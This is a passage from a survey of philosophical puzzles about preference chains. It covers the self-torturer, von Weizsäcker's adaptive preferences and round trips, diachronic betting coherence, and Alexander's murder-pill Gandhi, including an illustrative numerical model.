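Tenenbaum and Raffman give smoking as another example. If every cigarette does a little damage, a smoker can weigh the growing damage against the pleasure and find a point to stop. Suppose instead that every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Each one then offers the same pleasure at the same risk. Someone might accept that risk each time but reject the near-certainty of cancer that comes from smoking for decades. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that standard decision theory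 seems to require such a person to either always smoke or never smoke, yet they find it perfectly reasonable to smoke a few cigarettes and quit.

Unnoticeable differences don't always produce cyclic preferences. Someone running a bath can't see the water rise from one moment to the next, but this doesn't make them prefer more water at every moment, because they know that it is rising and that a full bath is better than a flooded floor.

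### Vague boundaries without a cycle

In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson argues that vagueness can produce the puzzle without a cycle. He begins with Richard Tuck's example of a shepherd who wants to build a cairn (a heap of stones that marks a path) before nightfall. The shepherd reasons that one stone can't make the difference between a cairn and a scattering of stones, so there is no point in fetching the next one. The same reasoning applies to every stone, and by nightfall there is no cairn.

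Elson then makes the example precise. A cairn needs at least 15 stones. Each stone takes half an hour to move, and the shepherd has ten hours left but would rather watch television, so he should watch for two and a half hours and then start work. His preferences are transitive. He likes a cairn of 15 stones best, then one of 16, then 17, and so on. No stones and a free day is worse than any of these, and 14 stones is worse still, because he does nearly all the work and gets no cairn.

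If "cairn" becomes vague again, the cut-off might be 13 stones, or 15, or 17. Each cut-off gives the shepherd a slightly different ranking of the piles, but all of these rankings are transitive. He may not know which ranking is right, or there may be no right one, but neither would make his preferences circular.

A sorites paradox need not involve a preference cycle. The paradox is about whether a word such as "heap" applies to each item in a series, and it relies on the false assumption that one grain never matters. A person can wonder which grain makes the heap without preferring any amount of sand to any other.

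Elson treats the self-torturer the same way. In his illustration, each payment is worth 5 units to them, while the total disvalue of the pain grows by about a third with each setting. Going from 9 to 10 adds about 4.3 units of disvalue, which is less than the payment is worth, but going from 10 to 11 adds about 5.8, which is more. They should stop at 10, and by 16 they would be worse off than at the start. Real people's preferences aren't this exact, so the best setting will be somewhere in a blurred region. At each setting in that region, it seems incredible that this could be the place to stop, but advancing is still not always better.

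Tenenbaum and Raffman had briefly considered and rejected the comparison with a sorites. They said the self-torturer is deciding whether an increase in pain is worth the money, not looking for the last bearable pain. Elson replies that "worth the money" can be vague too. His reply seems right for steps that hurt slightly more, but he admits that it leaves the original version unsolved. If an advance makes no felt difference, it is hard to see what could justify refusing $10,000.

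In *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, Budolfson (2024) compares the case to the regulation of pollution. Economists often assume that some pollution is worth allowing for what it makes possible, but that beyond a certain level each further unit does more harm than good. Nobody infers that a society has cyclic preferences because it wants some pollution but not too much.

If the value of the whole series is the sum of the values of its steps, then a self-torturer who ends up worse off than they began must have taken at least one step that made them worse off, because gains can't add up to a loss. Those who think the cycle is real have to explain how a person could reasonably value each step so that the values don't sum to the value of the whole series.

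### Defending the cycle

Quinn thought the self-torturer's preferences really were intransitive. In his view, the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it, even though they will prefer to go further when they get there. If he is right, rationality involves more than following one's preferences at each moment.

Tenenbaum and Raffman agree that the self-torturer must stop, but see no need for a plan. If someone plans to stop at setting 25 and stops at 26, with more money and tolerable pain, it is hard to see what they have done wrong. Tenenbaum and Raffman base their explanation on "vague projects", such as writing a book or living a life relatively free of pain. Reading one more newspaper article never keeps a writer from finishing a book, but always reading one more does. Such a project therefore requires people to do enough for it overall, and permits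 them to work on it even when they would prefer to do something else.

On this view, the project of avoiding pain permits the self-torturer to refuse an offer they would prefer to accept. They must refuse at some point, but they don't have to refuse any particular offer. If they go to 1,000, the series of choices is irrational, even though no single choice in it is.

The best support for this view comes from one-off choices. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as the self-torturer's would be at a sensible stopping point. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse, and they will make no further offers. It seems permissible for Barry to accept, and perhaps he should. But someone facing the whole series has to stop somewhere, and if the best place to stop were at Barry's level of pain, a theory based only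 on pain and money would imply that Barry should refuse too.

Budolfson strengthens the challenge to standard decision theory by imagining someone who knows they are at their best setting and will get only one offer to advance. It may still seem reasonable for them to take $10,000 for a pain they can hardly notice, even though they know the next setting is worse for them overall. Budolfson notes that many would reply that ignoring insignificant losses is exactly the habit that causes trouble in a sorites. The reply has force because the person already knows that the extra money isn't worth the extra pain. Barry's case is harder to dismiss because nobody has told him where his best setting is.

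Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, also defends the cycle but sees a different puzzle in it. The paper argues that it is misleading to say that rational choices lead the self-torturer to an option that serves their preferences worse than the one they started with. Like the coffee drinker, the self-torturer would prefer another option wherever they stopped. By Andreou's later rule about categories, the self-torturer goes wrong by ending up in a terrible position when they could have ended up in a fantastic one.

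Andreou can avoid Nebel's argument by separating what a person prefers from what is better for them. According to that argument, if 1,000 is terrible, 999 is worse than 1,000, 998 is worse than 999, and so on, then every setting down to 0 should be terrible too. But the self-torturer may rationally prefer 1,000 to 999 even though 999 is better for them. Andreou then needs to explain why it is rational to prefer an outcome one knows is worse for oneself, and Budolfson presses her on this point. *The Categorial and the Relational in Rational Choice* (2024) also examines whether her categories can do what she needs in the self-torturer's case.

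Williamson (2024), in *Managing Temptation*, describes a more familiar self-torturer, who has a month to write a paper and has just bought a video game. Each day they prefer one more day of play to one more day of writing, but they would rather not play at all than play for 30 days and write nothing. Williamson thinks such cyclic preferences can be rational only if the person can make a plan and carry it out. Suppose they plan to stop after ten days but also play on the eleventh. Andreou would attribute this to second-guessing the plan too often. Williamson thinks temptation must also be involved, and that someone who endorses the plan can't identify with the urge that makes them break it. On this view, the player is divided on day 11, but their values haven't changed, because they still rank the possible numbers of days of play as they did on day 1.

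## Chains in which each step changes the judge

Economists usually judge a policy by whether it gives people more of what they prefer. This is harder if the policy also changes what they prefer. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the length of the table. Someone who knew how the rod changed could still use it, so von Weizsäcker looks for a rule about how preferences change.

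The coffee drinker and the self-torturer each keep the same preferences throughout, but in von Weizsäcker's model, each step can change the preferences used to judge the next one.

### Baskets and the preferences they produce

A basket is a list of goods with the amount of each that a person consumes. Someone who keeps consuming the same basket gradually develops certain preferences, which von Weizsäcker calls "induced" by that basket. In the simpler of his two versions, the "class room model", this takes one period, so today's preferences are those induced by yesterday's basket. In the other version, preferences change continuously. Both versions consider only the effect of a person's own past consumption. His later book (2024) also covers the influence of other people, including advertisers.

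Baskets play the part of states here. Write ≻ₓ for the preferences of someone used to basket x. An improving sequence is a chain of baskets x₀, x₁, … in which each person prefers the next basket to their own:

xᵢ₊₁ ≻ₓᵢ xᵢ for every i.

This is the first half of the formula for a shifting evaluator. The definition does not include the second half, in which the original evaluator prefers the start to the finish, so an improving sequence may end well or badly by that evaluator's standards.

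Preferences are adaptive, in von Weizsäcker's sense, if someone who approves a change beforehand still approves it once they are used to it. In symbols, y ≻ₓ x implies y ≻ᵧ x. His example is a Berliner who would prefer to live in Paris. If this person has adaptive preferences, they will still prefer Paris after settling there. Fixed preferences always meet the condition because the move doesn't change the ranking.

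"Adaptive preferences" more often refers to preferences that philosophers distrust. Jon Elster used the term for sour grapes, where people stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable. Amartya Sen worried about people who have been poor or oppressed for so long that they have learned to want very little, which makes their contentment weak evidence that their lives are going well. Both writers doubt certain preferences because of how people came to have them. Von Weizsäcker's definition only compares a person's rankings before and after a change, regardless of where the preferences came from, so a happy new Parisian and someone resigned to poverty could both satisfy it. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) still sees a close relation to Elster's meaning, because in both cases people value their actual situation more than they would if they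 were in a different one.

### A round trip in which everyone approves of the next move

People with adaptive preferences can still go in circles, even though those who have moved on don't want to go back. Von Weizsäcker shows this with three baskets, A, B and C. He doesn't say what they contain, but homes are a good example, with A in the city, B in a suburb and C in a village.

| Where the person lives | Best | Middle | Worst |
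|---|---|---|---|
| City (A) | Suburb | City | Village |
| Suburb (B) | Village | Suburb | City |
| Village (C) | City | Village | Suburb |

The city dweller would like a garden but thinks the village is too remote. After a few years in the suburb, they have grown fond of greenery, want more of it, and no longer miss the city. In the village they have all the greenery they want but begin to miss the theatres, and they now think the suburb has neither greenery nor theatres.

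Each of the three rankings is transitive. The preferences are also adaptive, meaning that after each move the person still prefers their new home to the one they just left. But the approved moves lead from the city to the suburb, then to the village, and then back to the city.

The first two rankings match the wine drinker's rankings before and after the course. If the person stops in the village, they end up in the home they originally ranked last, which fits the formula for a shifting evaluator with n = 2. The third ranking leads them back to the home where they started.

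The same table illustrates Condorcet's paradox in voting theory. If a city dweller, a suburbanite and a villager voted on these homes, two would prefer the suburb to the city, two the village to the suburb, and two the city to the village. The majority's preferences would be cyclic even though no individual voter's were. In von Weizsäcker's example, the three voters are one person at different times.

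### When adaptive preferences rule out circles

Von Weizsäcker's Theorem 1 shows that no improving sequence returns to its starting point if preferences are adaptive and meet three further conditions. The theorem applies to baskets whose contents can vary by any amount, such as litres of milk and hours of heating.

The first condition is continuity. If someone prefers one basket to another, a small enough change in the baskets or in the person's preferences doesn't reverse this. The second is non-satiation, which means that people always prefer one basket to another if it has more of every good the other contains. The third, regularity, concerns indifference curves, which join baskets that a person finds equally good. With two goods, if two different sets of preferences have curves through the same basket, the curves must either coincide or meet only at that basket. With more than two goods,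 von Weizsäcker adds a condition about short cuts. Roughly, if an improving sequence leads from x through y to z, another must lead from x to z through some mixture of x and z.

The result is surprising because the definition of adaptive preferences compares only two baskets at a time, while an improving sequence can have any finite number of steps and move far from its starting point before turning back. The theorem doesn't apply to the three homes because they are separate options with nothing in between. If we extended the three rankings to every mixture of city, suburb and village life, either one of the theorem's conditions would fail or the preferences would not be adaptive everywhere.

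The full proof is long, but von Weizsäcker gives a short one for a special case. Suppose we can measure how satisfied a person with preferences q would be with basket x, and call this U(x; q). Let ρ(x) stand for the preferences that x produces. Now assume that people get the most out of a basket when they are used to it, so that U(x; ρ(x)) ≥ U(x; q) for any q. For an improving sequence from x₀ to xₙ, this gives

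U(x₀; ρ(x₀)) < U(x₁; ρ(x₀)) ≤ U(x₁; ρ(x₁)) < U(x₂; ρ(x₁)) ≤ U(x₂; ρ(x₂)) < … ≤ U(xₙ; ρ(xₙ)).

Each "<" holds because the person prefers the next basket to the one they have. Each "≤" holds because getting used to a basket never makes it less satisfying. The last number is therefore greater than the first, so the sequence cannot return to x₀, which would make the two numbers equal.

In the example of the three homes, the proof implies that if the suburb and the village both become at least as satisfying once the person is used to them, then the city must be more satisfying by a villager's preferences than by a city dweller's. So the person who moves back to the city will enjoy it less than they would have if they had kept a villager's tastes.

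But the short proof relies on the strong assumption that one person's satisfaction can be compared under two different sets of preferences, as if a city dweller's 7 and a villager's 7 were the same amount. In his 2005 paper, von Weizsäcker says that such numbers are not comparable, and his definition of adaptive preferences doesn't need them. The long proof doesn't use them either, which is why it needs conditions such as regularity.

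How often people's preferences are adaptive is a separate question. Von Weizsäcker points to studies of habit formation, in which people who bought more of something in the past want more of it now. He contrasts this with "anti-adaptive" preferences, where whatever a person has just given up starts to look better. Someone who preferred tea whenever they had coffee, and coffee whenever they had tea, could return to where they started in two steps.

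Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, agrees that people often come to value what they are used to, such as familiar food. He is less convinced by von Weizsäcker's argument that preferences must be adaptive because human behaviour would be completely unpredictable if they were anti-adaptive. Vanberg notes that there may be other possibilities. The example of the three homes suggests that he is right to be cautious, because even preferences that pass von Weizsäcker's test two options at a time can lead someone in a circle.

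### What can be reached and what is better

Theorem 2 starts from the absence of circles. Suppose that no improving sequence returns to its start, and that a person with a given budget eventually settles on the same basket whatever their tastes were at first. Under continuity and non-satiation, there is then a function V, which assigns a number to every basket, such that

V(y) > V(x) if and only if some improving sequence leads from x to y.

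V stays the same while the person's preferences change. To prove V exists, von Weizsäcker looks at what the person would buy with each budget once their tastes settled. If there are no circles, these long-run purchases are as consistent as those of someone whose preferences never change, and V is the utility function such a person would have.

The theorem also implies that the preferences are adaptive. If someone preferred y to x while used to x, but preferred x to y while used to y, they could go from x to y and back, which would be a circle. No V can exist for the three homes, because the suburb would need a higher number than the city, the village a higher number than the suburb, and the city a higher number than the village.

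V shows only which baskets a person can reach through approved steps, not how good each basket is for them. The wine drinker can reach the cellar by taking the course. If the owner of the cellar doesn't want to give it up, V is highest for the cellar, then the course, then no course. The beginner ranks the cellar last without disputing any fact behind V, since they can accept that a route to the cellar exists and take this as a reason to avoid the course.

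Von Weizsäcker wants V to do more than record routes. He considers someone who prefers A when used to A and B when used to B, so that neither ranking can settle which is better. He suggests that B is in a certain sense superior if small improvements lead from A to B and none lead back. To support this, he needs a reason to think that improving sequences are good for the people who follow them, and the reason he gives is an assumption.

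### The Improvement Axiom and its critics

According to the Improvement Axiom, people would rather follow an improving sequence than keep its starting basket indefinitely, as long as they expect that such sequences never bring them back to the start. They needn't know exactly how their preferences will change. Von Weizsäcker considers the axiom a weak assumption, because most people want their lives to improve even though they know their wants will change as a result.

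Von Weizsäcker makes no other comparison between different sets of preferences. Some economists, including Sen, have used "meta-preferences", which are preferences about which preferences to have. Von Weizsäcker objects that if a person's meta-preferences never change, the theory goes back to assuming fixed preferences.

Vanberg points out that the axiom introduces a new kind of preference. Elsewhere in the theory, people compare one basket with another at a given moment, but here they compare whole sequences. He also doubts that the axiom is always true. Someone might happily agree to a series of steps that teaches them to play and love the piano. Alcohol and tobacco can also make people who have had them want more, so preferences for them may well be adaptive. But it is much less plausible that a person would choose that whole sequence in advance.

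The wine drinker is a similar counterexample. The route through the course to the cellar is an improving sequence that doesn't return to its start, but a beginner who could see all of it would turn it down. The axiom is more believable for people who can't see far ahead. It can't help us decide whether a chain of approved steps has gone wrong, because it assumes that the person at the start would have welcomed the chain.

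Von Weizsäcker suggests that if z is at the end of an improving sequence from x, z may count as better than x even when the person at x disagrees. Vanberg's most serious objection is that this judgement is the economist's and not the person's. It could even justify coercion. If z really is better, a government might skip the intermediate steps and impose z, as a parent might force a child to play the piano.

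Von Weizsäcker wants economics to respect people's choices simply because they are theirs, so he isn't setting out to defend coercion. He puts his hope in entrepreneurs, who can introduce products that most people would have voted against but later come to value. But Vanberg asks why someone who cares mainly about freedom of choice would need a single correct ranking. Such a person could let people choose at each point, whether or not their preferences were adaptive.

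### Charging for the round trip

Suppose a relocation agent charges $100 for each move between the city, the suburb and the village, and a person, wherever they live, wants the next home enough to pay. After three moves, the person is back in the city and $300 poorer. The coffee drinker in the standard money pump lost money in the same way, but this person at no point had cyclic preferences.

This loss is harder to defend than a move to the village, which the villager can defend by saying that the city dweller was wrong about village life. Assuming the moves don't affect how much the person cares about money, the city dweller, the suburbanite and the villager would all rather live in the city with the $300 than without it.

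The LessWrong discussion *a confusion about preference orderings* includes an exception, in which someone likes the whole history of going from A to B to C and back to A. If this person pays for each cycle, they are buying something they want, and their preferences among whole histories need not contain a cycle. Similarly, someone who moved house for the sake of variety could regard the $300 as the price of that variety.

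Otherwise, the agent's scheme works only on people who don't look beyond the next move. Suppose all three residents know what the later ones would do. The suburbanite knows that the villager would pay to return to the city. Moving to the village would therefore leave them back in the city and $300 down, so the suburbanite stays put. The city dweller predicts this too, and so pays $100 to move to the suburb, the home they like best.

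Foresight also stops the standard pump, but it protects only the city dweller, not the coffee drinker, from the Upfront Money Pump. Suppose the agent offers to let the city dweller stay in the city for a fee, then offers the suburb, then the village, stopping as soon as an offer is accepted. Someone who refuses an offer is still in the city and still has a city dweller's preferences, so they would accept the suburb, which they like more than the city, and refuse the village, which they like less. They therefore have no reason to pay the fee. The Upfront Money Pump requires a person's preferences to be cyclic while they stay put, and the city dweller's are not.

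So if a resident who makes the $300 round trip has made a mistake, it is probably that they didn't look far enough ahead. Each of their rankings is consistent, and a resident who couldn't have known how their tastes would change may not have made any mistake. To call that resident irrational, we would need a standard that their successive rankings violate only when taken together.

### Two spouses and one bookmaker

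David Christensen tested this kind of standard in 1991 with an example that Easwaran and Stern discuss in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*. A husband thinks there is a 25% chance of rain, and his wife thinks there is a 50% chance. A bookmaker bets $1 against the husband's $3 that it will rain, and $2 against the wife's $2 that it won't. Each spouse considers their own bet fair. If it rains, the couple lose $3 on his bet and win $2 on hers. If it stays dry, they win $1 on his bet and lose $2 on hers. Together they lose $1 either way.

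Christensen thinks it obvious that the spouses may disagree about the weather. He was criticizing a common argument about how one person should revise their beliefs over time. In that argument, a bookmaker bets with the same person on two occasions and wins whatever happens. Christensen argued that if a sure loss doesn't show that the couple are irrational, it doesn't show that one person whose opinions have changed is irrational either.

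Hedden goes further in *Time-Slice Rationality*, arguing that when judging rationality, the relation between a person's earlier and later selves is no different from the relation between two people. He holds that what someone ought to believe now doesn't depend directly on what they believed at other times, and that their beliefs about their own past or future opinions have the same role as their beliefs about other people's opinions.

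Part of Hedden's case comes from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine destroys a traveller in New York and creates exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the original traveller. Hedden thinks we can work out what each copy ought to believe from its present evidence, without first settling that question.

He applies this view to bets that exploit a change of mind. Suppose someone thinks that an event E is 50% likely, and that if E happens, another event H is 75% likely. But if they actually learn that E has happened, they will put H at only 65%. Before they find out about E, a bookmaker offers them a cent to accept two bets that they consider fair:

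- If E happens, they win $25 if H happens too and lose $75 if it doesn't.
- They win $5 if E happens and lose $5 if it doesn't.

If E does happen, he offers another cent for a third bet, in which they lose $35 if H happens and win $65 if it doesn't. At 65%, this also seems fair. If E doesn't happen, they lose $5 on the second bet. If E and H both happen, they win $30 on the first two bets and lose $35 on the third. If E happens without H, they lose $75 on the first bet and win $70 on the other two. In every case they lose $5, less the cent or two he paid them.

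Hedden treats these bets, like the money pump, as a Prisoner's Dilemma between two selves. The earlier self does better, by its own judgment, to accept the first two bets whatever the later self does, and the later self does better to accept the third whatever the earlier self did. Yet both would prefer that neither had bet. Hedden thinks that calling the two selves irrational assumes that one person's selves differ from separate people, which is the point in dispute.

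One objection is that a person usually cares about their future self, while the prisoners don't care about each other. Hedden answers that the person's present preferences should already include this concern. In the betting case, the two selves also want the same thing and lose only because they disagree about how to get it.

The relocation agent's customers are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because moving to the suburb is a good idea for the city dweller only if the suburbanite won't move on. If the later residents will complete the circle, the city dweller would do better to stay. A city dweller who knows how their later selves will choose can therefore avoid the loss, whereas Hedden's bettor can foresee everything and still lose.

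It is also unclear how much of Hedden's view carries over from beliefs to preferences. Hedden can criticise people who change their minds at random, such as his example Fickle Frank, a physicist who switches to a different interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without any new evidence. He holds that any body of evidence supports only one set of opinions, so Frank must be wrong for much of the day. But nothing like evidence seems to settle whether someone ought to prefer a suburb to a village. Someone who changed their mind about that several times a day would seem just as fickle as Frank, but Hedden could not criticise them in the same way. He discusses only beliefs in this article and leaves preferences for later work.

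### Shared interests and the chance to coordinate

The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom draws the opposite lesson from Christensen's example. The spouses share a bank account and can talk to each other, so he thinks they would be irrational, in the ordinary sense of the word, if they kept making bets like these without consulting each other. He discusses large investments with his own wife for this reason.

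Easwaran and Stern are closer to Rowbottom. They think that several people, or several selves of one person, are under pressure to make their beliefs fit together when they share a goal and can coordinate. A couple who are only chatting in a car park may disagree about whether it will rain. But if they are shopping for tonight's dinner, and one buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic while the other buys a roast to eat by the fire, they have made a mistake together.

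Both conditions, communication and a common goal, matter. Easwaran and Stern imagine two mathematicians in 1965, one in Berkeley and one in Leningrad, who each believe half of what is needed to solve a famous problem. The Cold War prevents them from communicating, so their failure is unfortunate but not irrational. Other people, such as members of opposing political parties, can communicate but have no common goal. Easwaran and Stern put the biblical Saul in a similar position, because his values change so much on the road to Damascus that he may reasonably see his earlier self as a competitor.

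Their account concerns beliefs, but it suggests a way to divide up the round trip. The city dweller, the suburbanite and the villager disagree about where to live, so no shared goal requires them to settle on one home, but they all want to keep their money. On the first lap, they may be unable to coordinate, because the city dweller doesn't know what the villager will want. By the third lap, the person remembers paying for the same moves twice. If the person still considers only the next home, they are making the mistake Rowbottom describes.

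Some people will feel that even the first lap was foolish. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?*, tries to explain such reactions without assuming that a person's choices must fit together over time. In his simplest case, someone pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and then another nickel to swap back. He argues that people want to be able to tell plausible and flattering stories about themselves, partly because others prefer predictable teammates. On his account, we find a series of choices irrational when the person could have hidden an embarrassing change of mind but didn't.

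Doody tests this with two imaginary game shows. In the first, a contestant puts a $50 voucher in the box with a beach holiday, expecting to choose it, but then decides they would rather go skiing. They take the other box and lose the voucher. In the second, the contestant doesn't know which box contains the holiday they want, so they put the voucher in the likelier one. They guess wrong, take the other box, and also lose $50. Only the first contestant seems irrational. He thinks this is because the first could have taken the beach holiday and the voucher and appeared to have wanted this all along, while the second had no way to hide their bad luck.

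The villager could do something similar by staying in the village and describing the two earlier moves as a long search for peace and quiet. Paying to return to the city makes it obvious that the search failed. On Doody's account, returning may be a mistake, because someone who cares now about how their life looks has a reason not to go back. But a villager who didn't care would have no such reason, and Doody thinks we shouldn't fully trust our sense that this villager is irrational.

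## Which structure the murder-pill slope has

In the frozen-values test, one evaluator, whose values are held constant, compares all the states in a chain. Gandhi could take this test before any pills by comparing all 101 states he might end up in, from no pills and no money to a hundred pills and $100 million. He would judge them all as the pacifist he is now, even the states in which he would have become a very different person.

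Suppose the original Gandhi ranks the last state below the first, as the story assumes. If he also prefers every state to the one before it, his preferences are cyclic, and the chain could go wrong even if the pills left his values alone. But if he would refuse some step that a later Gandhi accepts, the chain gets past that step only because the evaluator has changed. The original Gandhi might have cyclic preferences as well, but they aren't needed to explain the slope.

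### The sixth pill

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Alexander imagines the original Gandhi soberly deciding to accept $5 million to become 5% less reluctant to murder. Perhaps 95% is the lowest level at which he can be sure of still pursuing his pacifist ideals. He would therefore want to take five pills and refuse the sixth. But the decision about the sixth pill falls to 95%-Gandhi, who thinks of the original as a "stuck-up goody-goody". 95%-Gandhi doesn't want to become a murderer either, but he wouldn't mind dropping to 90%.

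The original Gandhi rejects the sixth step and 95%-Gandhi endorses it, so the evaluator has shifted. Nothing in this part of the story suggests that either man has cyclic preferences. Alexander's general lesson also involves a shifting evaluator. He thinks real slippery slopes resemble Gandhi's when every change to the rules also changes people's views about which further changes to make. He suspects that the Catholic Church keeps some traditional practices because giving one up might weaken people's respect for tradition and make them want to give up others.

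The test gives the same result for Alexander's late-night computer game. He describes himself as a hyperbolic discounter, meaning that he cares much more about the next few minutes than about anything later, and cares about all later times almost equally. At midnight he wants to play until 12:10 and then sleep, but at 12:10 he wants to play until 12:20, because those are now the next ten minutes. The passing of time changes what he wants, as the pill does in the murder-pill case. Williamson's video-game player, by contrast, ranked the possible numbers of days of play in the same way throughout.

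The post also includes a slope on which nobody's values change. In an imaginary country, 49% of people are atheists who hate religion, and the rest belong to 51 religions with 1% each. The Zoroastrians dislike the Taoists and go along with banning them, and later with banning the Sikhs and the Jains. If the three banned groups drop out of politics, the atheists make up 49 of the remaining 97 percentage points, which is a majority, and can ban Zoroastrianism too. Each Zoroastrian's preferences stay the same and are transitive, but the members of the deciding majority change. The slope has a shifting evaluator only if we count the majority as an evaluator.

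### A Gandhi with numbers

Alexander gives no formula for Gandhi's preferences. The one below is purely an illustration, with numbers picked to fit his story, and it doesn't come from him or from any other writer discussed here. Let r be a Gandhi's present reluctance to murder, on a scale from 100 for the original to 0 for the murderer. He values a state with reluctance x and m million dollars at

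uᵣ(x, m) = m − (r − x)²/10.5.

Every Gandhi wants more money and likes his own level of reluctance to murder best. The formula squares the distance from that level, so he hardly minds a small change but strongly dislikes a large one. With a divisor of 10.5, or any other between 9 and 11, the original Gandhi would most like to take five pills.

Each pill adds $1 million and takes away one point, so every Gandhi gains 1 − 1/10.5, or about 0.9, by taking one more. The original Gandhi, looking ahead and judging by his own values, puts the worth of k pills at k − k²/10.5.

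| Pills taken | Total, by the original's values | Latest pill, by the original's values | Latest pill, by the values of the Gandhi who takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.90 | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| 5 | +2.62 | +0.14 | +0.90 |
| 6 | +2.57 | −0.05 | +0.90 |
| 11 | −0.52 | −1.00 | +0.90 |
| 100 | −852.38 | −17.95 | +0.90 |

The original Gandhi would consider the sixth pill only a slight mistake. He would still prefer taking ten pills to taking none, but not eleven or more. Every entry in the last column is 0.90, but each is a different Gandhi's valuation, so their sum of about +90 isn't any Gandhi's valuation of the whole series.

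Each Gandhi's preferences are transitive, because he assigns each state a single number and prefers the state with the higher number. The slope in this model therefore comes entirely from the shift in evaluators. The slope also requires that each Gandhi consider only the next pill and not bind himself in advance.

The formula also explains why Gandhi refuses the single pill. Going from 100 to 0 at once costs him 10,000/10.5, so he would want more than $952 million, and the offer is $1 million. If the same change is split into k equal steps, each step costs the Gandhi who takes it only $952/k² million, and all k together cost $952/k million. A hundred steps would need a little over $9.5 million in total, and at $1 million a pill Gandhi receives more than ten times that. A thousand steps would need about $952,000, and a million steps about $952.

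Shifting values alone wouldn't have this effect. Suppose each Gandhi still liked his own level best but counted every lost point as a $2 million loss. The original Gandhi would refuse the first pill. If he counted each point as a $500,000 loss instead, he would accept all hundred pills and approve of the result even by his original values. Splitting the change into smaller steps wouldn't make it cheaper in either case. The slope arises because a small loss bothers each Gandhi far less than its proportional share of a large one, and because each pill resets the level from which he measures the loss.

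The formula's least realistic feature is probably that each Gandhi dislikes becoming more pacifist as much as becoming less so. This fits the 95%-Gandhi who sneers at the original, but someone could lose some of his scruples and miss them. If the pills made Gandhi more likely to kill but he kept ranking states as the original did, he would stop at five pills.

### A measure of progress without pacifism

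Von Weizsäcker's function V gives one state a higher number than another exactly when some improving sequence leads to it. In the model it is easy to work out. No Gandhi approves a step unless it leaves him richer, because any change in his reluctance is a cost to him. And if the steps can be as small as we like, any extra sum of money, even a cent, is enough to take him to any level of reluctance. One state can therefore be reached from another exactly when it contains more money:

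V(x, m) = m.

V exists even though the theorem that guarantees such a function doesn't cover this case. The theorem assumes that people always want more of every good, and no Gandhi wants more pacifism than he has. Gandhi's preferences are also adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense, because a Gandhi who approves of a pill before taking it still approves afterward. His approved steps can't lead him in a circle, since each one makes him richer.

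In 2005 von Weizsäcker proposed V as the basis for a concept of "progress" that still applies when people's preferences change. By that measure, Gandhi makes progress whenever his bank balance grows, whether or not he remains a pacifist. V ranks a murderer with $100 million above a pacifist with $99 million, and a pacifist with $101 million above both.

Von Weizsäcker had consumer goods in mind, and it is less strange to call it progress when someone happily moves in small steps from one diet to another. But when he calls one basket superior because small steps lead to it, he relies on "exploiting the fact that preferences change" along the way, as does the person selling Gandhi the pills.

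The result depends on the steps being able to shrink without limit. If no pill can be weaker than one point, each point of change costs at least $95,000, and pacifism still has a small price.

### The same pills with one unchanging judge

Several phrases in Alexander's post suggest another reading, in which the case is a spectrum argument like the one that leads from agony to a hangnail. A Gandhi with 1% less reluctance to murder is "still pretty pacifist", he might be "nearly indistinguishable in his actions from the original", and the first pill is "basically a free million dollars". A reader can extend this to every pill, so that 98%-Gandhi is nearly indistinguishable from 99%-Gandhi, 97%-Gandhi from 98%-Gandhi, and so on down to the murderer. The case would be a spectrum argument if the original Gandhi, judging throughout by his original values, agreed that each pill was harmless at every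 level but still found the total change appalling.

The model's numbers can also describe this Gandhi. Suppose he always compares two states by the gap between them. At any level, he thinks d points of reluctance are worth giving up for more than $(d²/10.5) million. Each point on its own is worth about $95,000 to him, so he approves of every pill. But he values eleven points together at about $11.5 million, so he would rather have no pills than eleven pills and $11 million, which makes his preferences cyclic before he takes any pill.

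The Gandhi with cyclic preferences takes the same pills, in the same order and for the same payment, as the Gandhi whose values shift, but they answer the frozen-values test differently. When asked at the start whether going from 95 to 94 would be worth another million, the Gandhi with cyclic preferences says yes and the one whose values shift says no.

At least one pill must change what Gandhi does, because if each Gandhi behaved exactly like the one before, the last would behave exactly like the first and nobody would die. Suppose he would start killing only if his reluctance fell below 40% of its original level. The original Gandhi, knowing this and caring only about deaths and donations, would gladly take sixty pills and refuse the sixty-first. His preferences would be transitive. If he didn't know the exact threshold, he might stop well before it to be safe, which may be what Alexander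 means by the level at which Gandhi can be "absolutely sure".

Alexander's version has shifting evaluators, because his remarks about the sixth pill show that the original Gandhi wants to stop and a later one doesn't. A retelling that omits those remarks and includes only the claim that each pill seems a good bargain could fit either shifting evaluators or intransitive preferences.

### Putting the values into the outcome

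Someone might object that the shift depends only on how we describe the options. If each option included Gandhi's reluctance, he would choose between pairs such as "$6 million and 94% reluctance" and "$5 million and 95% reluctance". A single ordering could then rank all the pairs, and no preferences would need to change. Pettigrew discusses a general strategy of this kind, the "Unchanging Utility Solution", in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018).

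Some economists have recommended something similar for differences between people. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, quotes Serge-Christophe Kolm, who wanted to place whatever makes two people's preferences differ "within the object of the preferences". Kenneth Arrow proposed counting both wine and the ability to enjoy it as goods. The beginner in the wine-tasting example and the owner of the cellar would then have the same preferences over a longer list of goods.

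The objection is correct that people can rank such pairs. The original Gandhi does so whenever he compares states, because a state includes the values he would have in it. But he and 95%-Gandhi still disagree when the options include values. 95%-Gandhi ranks "$6 million and 94%" above "$5 million and 95%", and the original Gandhi ranks it below.

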